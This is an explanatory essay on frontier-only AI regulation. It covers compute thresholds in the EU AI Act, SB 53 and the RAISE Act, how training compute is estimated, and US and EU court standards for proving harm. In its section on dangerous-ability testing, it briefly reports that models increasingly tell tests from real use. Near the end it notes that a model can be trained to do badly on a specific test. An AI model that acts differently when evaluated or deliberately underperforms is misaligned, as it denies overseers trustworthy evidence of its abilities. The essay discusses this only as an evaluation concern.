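# Must rules that cover only the largest AI training runs show harm from those runs?

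## What the rules cover and what it means to show harm

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only to the largest models, or only to the companies that build them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for a general-purpose model (one that can write, code and answer questions across many subjects) once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and add a revenue test of $500 million a year, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining frontier model*.

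A frontier-only rule covers only the largest AI training runs, and its covered class is the models or companies it applies to. Much of the dispute over such rules is about whether a government must first show harm from the models it singles out, and what would count as showing it.

### Training compute

A modern AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. To train it, developers repeatedly feed it examples, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly. A training run is the first and largest stage of this process. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then tune the model for particular uses in shorter stages.

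Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute measures an amount, not speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed.

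Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for AI developers, gives the usual approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model reads. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, explains on its methods page *Estimation* that the 6 comes from the two passes the computer makes for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more.

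Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's, so the EU's law covers the model and California's does not. The run would take about 16,000 A100 chips twelve weeks at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that real training runs reach only 30 to 50 percent of full speed, so the developer would need two or three times as many chips.

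The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and Epoch AI counts only the active parameters in those models. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the estimate would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

There is also some choice in what to include. The European Commission counts the computing that a developer spends on generating private artificial training data, even data it then throws away. It leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only the first big stage, since later tuning usually adds about 1 percent and anyone who adjusted a finished model would otherwise have to measure again. (They accept that later improvements can raise a model's abilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.)

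The developer knows its own figure fairly well, and the Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. Outsiders know much less. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives the model above a range of 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. The top of that range is above California's threshold. A state that wants to know which developers its rules cover may therefore have to rely on what developers report, unless it can check with the company that rented out the chips.

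### Why a law might name a number

The case for using compute rests on three loose correlations. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They favour it because the alternatives are hard to use. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists, whereas a company can estimate compute before it starts training.

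Their other argument is that a high threshold spares universities and most small firms because training runs that large are expensive. At the prices they assume, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in chip time and 10^26 about $70 million. Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above the EU's threshold by June 2025.

A revenue test spares small firms more directly because it measures the company instead of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument that dangerous systems should not be identified by the model alone, because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

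### What counts as showing harm

The plainest way to show harm is to point to damage already done. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and Bengio and colleagues regard these harms as well documented, though they find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Such damage is hard to dispute, but it supports a rule about training runs above 10^26 FLOP only if models from those runs caused it, so a fraud committed with a small image generator would not count. A record without damage is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it.

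"Showing harm" can also mean showing a dangerous ability in tests. Researchers ask a model to do the harmful thing, or a safe stand-in for it, under controlled conditions where there is no victim. The results are often unclear. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Such a result would not be enough if the law required the government to prove that a model had the ability, but the company would fail if the law required it to prove that the model did not. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

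Another kind of evidence is the reasoned forecast. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count as evidence "not only observed harms" but also modelling, simulation and comparison with earlier technologies. Casper and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. But informed people make different forecasts, and Bommasani and colleagues say that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are.

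So "there is no evidence of harm" can be true in the first sense and false in the other two, and two people can argue about it without noticing that they are using different senses. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

### Who has to show it

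A legislature can write the numerical threshold into a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that statutes are slow and politically difficult to pass, but they have more democratic legitimacy and are not vulnerable to several of the legal challenges that can overturn an agency's definition.

An agency writing a rule has more to do. It generally needs a statute that authorises the rule. In the United States it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final text and then wait at least 30 to 60 days. The process can take from several months to several years. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the agency may also have to persuade a court that it had the power to act. Much of the evidence arrives through the comments. *Honest Brokers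 in AI Regulation* (2026) examines what those comments contain, and cites earlier work warning that regulated companies can gain control of a decision through the volume and technical difficulty of what they submit.

Agencies can also designate a particular model or company, and a compute threshold can determine who bears the burden of proof. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. This is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that it holds until the developer proves otherwise. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it must make the case from the model's abilities, number of users and similar criteria.

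An official who wants to block one model needs evidence of how that model behaves. Knowing that models of its size tend to be risky helps very little. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand safety measures from a developer, up to recalling a model from the market. To find out how a model behaves, the Commission can request information and run its own evaluations.

### Dangerous, or more dangerous than the rest

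Suppose tests show that every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP can break into a poorly defended company network, and nobody has tested models trained with 3 × 10^25. The tests would show that the covered models are dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous than the models the rule leaves out. If the smaller models break in just as often, the threshold does not separate models that pose this danger from models that do not. Conversely, the largest models may be far more capable than the rest without yet being able to do anything alarming.

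Incidents or tests on one side of the line can answer the first question, but answering the second requires running the same tests on both sides. That is more work, and developers of small models have little reason to pay for it. A legislature might also exempt small developers for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the cost of compliance or of supervising hundreds of them, without claiming that their models are safe.

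Lawyers call a rule underinclusive if it leaves out cases that pose the same danger as those it covers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a model for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Specialised models like this need far less compute than large language models, so a rule against chemical weapons would miss them if it covered only models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

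A rule is overinclusive if it covers cases that do not pose the danger it is aimed at. For example, a company might train a chatbot wastefully, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and end up with a model no more capable than older ones that anyone can download for free. The company would still owe every duty that applies to training runs of that size.

A single threshold can both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones, and moving it to reduce one fault tends to make the other worse. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that adding a second test with "or" (over the compute threshold, or as capable as models over it) widens the class and guards against missing dangerous models. Adding one with "and" (over the threshold, and above a certain cost) narrows the class and guards against catching harmless ones.

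### How much the duty matters

How well a rule must fit, and how much proof it needs, depend on what it requires people to do. Casper and colleagues divide regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that thin evidence can be a fair reason to delay a ban, but that if governments know too little about the risks, they have a reason to start collecting information now by requiring developers to register models or publish safety plans.

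This depends on mistakes doing little damage. If a state wrongly makes a company publish a safety plan, the company loses some staff time, but if it wrongly bans a model, the company loses the product and its customers can no longer use it. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unneeded paperwork "practically negligible", but they base this on a comparison with a long list of possible disasters and don't estimate what the paperwork would cost. They note that the leading developers have already promised to take the more burdensome measures they list, such as risk assessments, which makes the claim easier to believe for those companies than for a newcomer.

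Another objection is that light duties lead to heavy ones, since lawmakers may use what companies disclose to justify restricting them. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that the disclosures would then have persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. That does little to reassure a developer that expects lawmakers to misread its disclosures.

Heim and Koessler reach a similar scale by considering measurement. They argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and less final the duties based on it should be. They would use the compute figure to trigger notification and testing, and base most restrictions on the test results. A few precautions could be based on compute alone, provided that developers may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

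## How courts have treated rules for a single class of firm

American judges also vary the proof they require, depending mainly on who made the rule. A legislature can single out one kind of business with almost no evidence. An agency needs more, and the amount depends on the statute it acts under.

### Legislatures may take one step at a time

In 1953 Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses, or moving a customer's old lenses into new frames, without a prescription from an optometrist or ophthalmologist. The law exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses. Opticians sued, and a district court struck down much of the law, partly because an optician with ordinary equipment can measure a broken lens and copy it.

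In *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld every part of the law that the opticians had challenged. Justice William O. Douglas accepted that the law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases". But he reasoned that legislators might have thought prescriptions mattered often enough to require one every time, or that sending people to eye doctors would catch diseases early. The second reason was weak, as Douglas partly admitted, because an optician could reuse an old prescription without a new examination. He held that a law need not be consistent with its aims in every respect.

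The opticians also complained that the law covered them but exempted shops selling ready-made glasses. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection broadly requires a state to treat people in similar positions alike. Douglas answered that reform "may take one step at a time", starting with the part of a problem that seems most acute to legislators. He wrote that, for all the record showed, the ready-made trade might be small in Oklahoma or might raise different problems. Oklahoma had not proved either point, but the Court held the lack of evidence against the opticians.

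Lawyers call this approach rational-basis review. The Court explained how little a law needs to pass it in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A 1984 federal law required cable television operators to get a local government franchise, but exempted systems that served only commonly owned or managed buildings and did not use public streets. Some companies put a satellite dish on one roof and ran wires to the neighbouring buildings. They needed a franchise if the buildings had different landlords, but not if one landlord owned them all.

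An appeals court could not see why ownership should matter and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for facts that would justify the distinction. The FCC replied that it knew of no good reason beyond one that a judge on the panel had already suggested, and the court struck the distinction down.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that challengers must disprove every conceivable reason for a distinction, whether or not Congress had that reason in mind. A legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", so it did not matter that the Commission had found no support for the distinction. Thomas then offered two reasons of his own. Systems under one owner might tend to be small, and the costs of regulating very small systems might outweigh the benefits. Separate owners might also face a monopoly, because a company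 that had wired one building could reach the next for the cost of a few feet of cable, while a rival would have to buy another dish. Thomas called Congress's choice of exactly where to draw the line "virtually unreviewable".

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called this test "tantamount to no review at all", since somebody can always imagine a reason. He wanted more than a plausible explanation when Congress burdens one group and spares another in a similar position. He also noted that the Commission used to exempt systems with fewer than 50 subscribers and that Congress left this exemption out of the 1984 law, so Congress may have rejected the argument about small size that Thomas relied on. This is a good point about the law, but it doesn't change the outcome under the majority's test, and no other justice joined him.

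Rational-basis review does not apply where a law sorts people by race or a similar "suspect" trait, or where it infringes a fundamental right such as free speech. The cable companies had argued that the franchise rule burdened their speech and should therefore face a stricter test, but the Court left that argument for the lower court.

### Agencies may act before the harm

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Companies that made lead additives argued that these words required proof that lead from cars had, by itself, caused actual harm. Such proof would have been hard to supply, because people take in lead from food, old paint and the air, and lead in the blood has the same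 effect whatever its source.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, sided with the agency by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger someone is to threaten harm, so a hurricane endangers a town even if the storm leaves it untouched.

The companies' fallback argument was that the harm must at least be probable, and Wright rejected that too. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can justify a rule, just as a large chance of lesser harm can. He relied on a 1975 case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several communities with drinking water. Doctors had only an unproved theory that swallowing the waste caused cancer. The court still found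 a danger because cancer is so serious, but it gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping.

Wright also let the EPA consider lead from cars as one contribution to people's total exposure. This bears on disputes about the marginal risk of AI models, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A regulator in the EPA's position would not have to show that the model was enough to cause the harm by itself, but it would still need evidence that the model added significantly to the risk.

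The outcome depended on the statute's wording. A neighbouring section of the Act covered pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, and Wright read those words as requiring actual harm. He thought the stricter requirement made sense there because listing a pollutant under that section imposed a long series of expensive duties on the states. The House of Representatives had also passed a version of the lead provision that would have required "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but Congress dropped that requirement before the bill became law. Congress can thus decide how much proof an agency needs, and may do so in a few words that attract little attention at the time.

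### The Benzene case and significant risk

The EPA had published three reviews of lead's health effects, taken comments, and concluded that lead from cars posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reached no such conclusion before it tightened the limit on benzene in 1978.

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. For anything that causes cancer, its policy was to presume that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost about $266 million in equipment and around $200 million more in the first year, and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that existing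 exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. OSHA replied that nobody could measure the benefits precisely, so it had to choose the most protective limit.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on benzene exposure by five votes to four. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, concluded that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit of 10 parts per million. Plenty of evidence showed harm at exposures well above that level, but he called the evidence at 10 "sketchy at best". OSHA had left industry to prove that a safe level existed. Stevens instead put the burden on the agency to show that long-term exposure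 at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant and act on it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line. He did not require it to calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths. It could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

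He also suggested that if OSHA could justify a limit of 5 parts per million, it could still require employers to monitor the air and test workers' health at lower exposures. The results would show whether the limit should come down. Casper and colleagues argue for AI disclosure duties on much the same grounds.

Only three of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof and the two examples, though courts and OSHA have since followed it. One of the three, Chief Justice Warren Burger, wrote separately about the demand that OSHA quantify the risk well enough to call it significant, and admitted that "precisely what this means is difficult to say." Legal Planet's *climate change versus the benzene case* (2009), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that almost nothing in the statute supported a demand for numbers, and that such a demand leaves agencies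 to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be surer than they are. That seems a fair criticism of how the Court read the statute. But OSHA had a more basic problem than a missing number, because under its policy it did not matter whether there was any evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million.

### When an agency regulates only part of an industry

The FCC has repeatedly faced the complaint that its rules should have covered other firms too, which was not the main issue in the lead case or the Benzene case. In the 1970s it restricted joint ownership of a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community, but it made existing owners break up only 16 "egregious" combinations, where the owner had a local monopoly. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this in *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), and held that a forecast about the public interest does not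 need complete factual support. Earlier, in *United States v. Midwest Video* (1972), the Court upheld a rule that applied to cable systems with at least 3,500 subscribers and allowed waivers for financial hardship.

An agency needs some evidence of a problem before it makes a rule. In *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit struck down rules meant to stop subscription channels from taking films and sport away from free television, because nothing in the record showed that the rules were needed. But limited evidence can be enough. In a later dispute over station ownership, the Commission asked for data and received none, and the law firm Severson reports that the court let it make a reasonable prediction from the fragments it had. The judges may have been more willing to accept limited data because the Commission was removing a restriction.

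An agency also has to show that its definition fits the statute. Wright gave great deference to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", but judges no longer have to defer to agencies in this way. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided in 2010 that the phrase covered motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court found the phrase ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court might choose whichever reading it thought better. If Congress used the word "frontier" without saying which agency should define it, developers could bring a similar case over which models it covers.

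### Why the designation of MetLife failed

Sometimes an agency singles out a company by name. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators, and let it place individual companies that are not banks under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. The council may do this if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the company's size, connections or mix of activities could threaten it even without such distress.

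In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, a large insurer, relying only on the financial distress ground. MetLife had met with the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. It sued the next month. Courthouse News reported that MetLife accused the council of relying on guesswork and fixating on the company's size.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the council's designation of MetLife, mainly because the council had broken its own published guidance and would not admit it. She did not hold that the council had to show past harm, or that it could not single out one company.

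The guidance listed six things the council would examine. Three of them, including how much a company had borrowed and how easily it could raise cash, were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to financial distress. The council assumed that MetLife was already in distress and examined what would follow, without ever assessing how likely that distress was. Collyer accepted that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but the council's lawyers insisted that its policy had not changed.

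In its guidance, the council also promised to find a threat only where the disruption to finance was severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. To meet that standard, the council mostly added up how much other firms had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one kind of security. MetLife wanted it to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that would protect those firms if MetLife failed to pay. The council refused because selling the collateral quickly could spread losses in another way. Collyer might have accepted that argument if the council had estimated those losses, but it had not. She wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." The council never projected what firms would actually lose, which of them would have to react, or how markets would be destabilised.

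Collyer's other ground was that the council had deliberately left out the costs of designation to MetLife, believing that the statute did not require it to weigh them. MetLife said the designation would cost it billions of dollars and might weaken the company it was supposed to make safer. Relying on *Michigan v. EPA*, a Supreme Court decision from the year before, Collyer held that the council could not count the benefits of its decision and ignore the costs.

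The judge remarked that measuring how interconnected MetLife was would have suited the statute's other ground, which the council had not used. So the case did not decide whether a company's size can be enough to justify regulating it more strictly. The government appealed and then settled in January 2018, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

In 2019 the council issued new guidance that put risky activities across an industry first and individual companies second. It also required the council to estimate how likely a company was to fall into distress and to weigh costs against benefits, as Collyer's ruling had suggested. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) replaced it and dropped those requirements. On 25 March 2026 the council proposed to bring back most of the 2019 guidance, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise.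 The proposed condition for naming a company is that the risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed through an activities-based approach", as quoted by another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

The proposal would also raise the amount of damage the council must foresee. PolicyRisk's *FSOC Sharpens Tools to Tame Wall Street's Nonbank Behemoths* explains that the council would have to expect "severe damage" to the economy, whereas the 2023 test was whether a company could "substantially impair" financial stability. Jonathan Gould, a senior bank regulator, had worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer. In American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, he welcomes the analysis of costs and benefits as a chance to ask whether treating a company like a bank would reduce the risk. The two statutory grounds have stayed the same throughout. If a law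 let an agency designate AI developers, the agency's burden of proof could change in the same way whenever the government changed.

### Rules that restrict or require speech

The Supreme Court is far less tolerant of gaps in a law that restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to children. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

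California argued that its legislature could make a prediction from conflicting studies. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the state had to identify an actual problem and show that violent games caused it. The studies found at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and one of the main researchers had found effects of about the same size from television cartoons, which California had not restricted. Scalia treated that omission as a reason to doubt that the state was pursuing its stated aim, since a law that leaves out equally harmful speech may be meant to punish a speaker legislators dislike. The Court had drawn no such inference from the exemption for ready-made glasses in the opticians' case.

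A law that singles out one company can be upheld even when speech is involved. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a federal law that named TikTok and required its Chinese parent company to sell it or have it shut out of the United States. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, but found that Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to what people said on the app. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

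TikTok objected that other companies collected similar data. The justices answered that the government did not have to address a whole problem at once, and that TikTok's scale and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently. They also found it reasonable for the government to infer that China might use its influence to obtain the data, even if it had not yet done so.

State AI laws mostly require developers to speak, by publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Courts tend to be lenient toward laws that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if they were reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

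A rule can fail even the lenient test. California required pregnancy centres without a medical licence to post notices saying so. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical harm, and objected that the requirement covered an oddly narrow group of speakers. A rule that covers only the largest AI training runs could face the same two objections.

Duties to give opinions are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court decided that the reports made companies take positions on contested subjects rather than just state facts, and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

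By that reasoning, a duty to report that a model broke into a company's network on a certain date should be fairly safe. A duty to publish safety procedures that the developer already follows should be too, although a developer could object to describing them in the state's terms. A duty to publish an estimate of how likely a model is to cause mass deaths looks more vulnerable to challenge, because informed people disagree about that likelihood. A state could reply that the estimate concerns the company's own product, as a drug maker's list of side effects does. The two Supreme Court decisions and the social media ruling do not settle which side would win.

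### Precaution and size in the European Union

European judges more readily accept action based on incomplete evidence, because EU law recognises a precautionary principle. This principle allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists are certain it is real.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU withdrew its permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer pointed out that the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent.

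But the court required officials to have a scientific assessment based on the best data available at the time, and it did not let them base a ban on a purely hypothetical risk. They may reject their scientific advisers' opinion only if they explain why, using evidence of comparable scientific weight. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the Benzene case, because officials do not have to show that the risk is more likely than not to be significant. It is still much stricter than the standard an American legislature has to meet.

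In 2025 the General Court decided two cases about the numerical threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. For example, these platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create.

Zalando, a fashion retailer that sells its own stock and hosts other merchants, had reported more than 83 million users. It argued that only people who had seen the other merchants' offers should count, and used those merchants' share of sales to estimate that there were about 31 million. In September 2025 the court ruled against it. Zalando had to provide data showing that it was under the threshold, but it could not tell which users had seen those offers, so the Commission was entitled to count them all.

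Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online marketplaces do not pose systemic risks, so a marketplace's size does not show whether it is dangerous. In November 2025 the court rejected this argument too. EU legislators have wide discretion, and the court thought they could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces might expose a great many people to illegal goods or content. It found the threshold of 45 million users neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate. The Commission did not have to prove that Amazon's own store had caused systemic harm.

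The argument carries over only partly to AI. User numbers directly measure how many people a harmful product could reach, so size is itself part of the danger. Training compute only roughly predicts what a model can do, and it does not measure reach. A developer therefore has a better argument than Amazon that crossing the threshold proves little about danger. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the developer rebut the presumption of systemic risk, whereas a platform with 45 million users cannot avoid designation by showing that it is safe.

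### A frontier-only AI rule under each test

Suppose a rule requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents.

If a state legislature passes it and a developer complains of unequal treatment, the state needs no evidence at all. It is enough that supervising hundreds of small developers might cost more than it would achieve, which is very close to one of the reasons Thomas gave in the cable case. The developer could prove that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP are just as dangerous and still lose. (The law might fail for some other reason, such as a conflict with federal law.)

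EU legislators would have to show somewhat more. They would need a reasoned basis for thinking that very large models pose serious risks, though the court would probably give them considerable discretion in choosing the threshold. Under the antibiotic and platform cases, they would not have to wait for a disaster or prove that each covered model was dangerous.

What an American agency must show depends on its statute. If the statute lets it act against whatever "will endanger" the public, tests of dangerous abilities and a reasoned forecast could be enough, and a low probability would matter less if the possible harm were mass deaths. Under a statute worded like OSHA's, the agency would have to find that models in the covered class pose a significant risk even with their existing safeguards. It could not presume that every model above the threshold was unsafe and leave developers to prove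 otherwise, unless Congress had shifted the burden to them. Evidence from smaller models would help only if the agency could explain why it applied to larger ones. OSHA faced a similar problem when it had to justify a rule for low exposures using what it knew about high ones. Only a statute with words like "has an adverse effect" would require the agency to show that people had already been harmed.

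An agency that designated one developer by name would need evidence about that developer. The compute figure would be open to the criticism Collyer made of MetLife's exposure figures, because it measures size without predicting what will happen. The agency would have to follow its own published tests, explain how the model could cause the harm it feared, and consider the cost. An order blocking a single model would have to meet at least the same requirements.

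The state is most likely to have to prove harm within the class under strict scrutiny. If a court decided that the requirement to publish a safety plan forced developers to give opinions on a contested subject, the state would have to identify an actual problem with these developers' models and show that the requirement was needed to solve it. It would also have to explain why it had left out smaller models that posed the same danger. If the court decided that developers only had to disclose facts, the state's burden would be lighter, though after the pregnancy centre case it would still have to point to a harm that was more than hypothetical.

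## 2023 and 2024: training compute becomes the legal line

When governments first wrote compute thresholds into binding rules, they had almost no record of harm from the largest models. President Joe Biden signed an executive order with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in June 2024. The European Commission explained in 2023 that the abilities of models above its threshold were "not yet well enough understood" and that these models could pose systemic risks. On that reasoning, a lack of evidence about the largest models was a reason to regulate them. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, quotes the Commission's explanation.

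The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was also high enough that, according to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. If the White House had required evidence of harm from models above the threshold, it would have had to wait at least until one existed.

### The scaling evidence

Governments did have evidence linking compute to ability. Researchers had compared many models and found that prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute, parameters and training data together, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which those from larger training runs clearly tend to make fewer errors. Developers acted on the pattern. The compute used to train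 notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

Models do not gain new abilities in proportion to the drop in their prediction errors. According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the scores jumped well above chance, and they kept rising with more compute. If the ability to do arithmetic can appear this abruptly, so might the ability to help someone build a weapon, and it might appear first in the next record-sized training run.

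Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are marked. A model may get steadily closer to the right sum, but a test that gives credit only for exact answers will show no progress until the model gets there. The article replies that exact answers are often what matters, borrowing the example of a self-driving car, where people care whether it crashes. The dispute may not matter much to a regulator, because the usual tests could give little warning even if the underlying progress is smooth.

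The larger gap in the evidence was that nobody had a law that predicted danger the way scaling laws predict errors in text. Erben and colleagues report that compute gives some guide to a model's average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Helping a novice make a pathogen is one such task. Nobody had measured a danger at either of the two thresholds. Cohere describes them as approximating the compute behind the most advanced models of the day, and Erben and colleagues think the EU's number probably had that origin.

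A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. Developers were also using much more compute. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs become ten times bigger in about 20 months. So a fixed threshold covers more models every year, while the models just below it also become more capable.

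### A filter for scrutiny

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses but defend compute, though only as a first filter. They break the design of a rule into five questions: which risks it should address, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. They would measure compute but base most restrictions on later tests.

They acknowledge that regulators impose these duties because large models might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. They compare this approach to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The agency carries out a fuller study only if it does. Exceeding the level does not show that the site is harming anything.

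They see two more advantages in using compute, besides its being available before training starts and sparing small firms. First, it is hard to evade. A developer who cuts compute while using the same methods ends up with a weaker model, whereas it is easier to train a model to do badly on a particular test. Second, outsiders can check it. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the model's design or training data.

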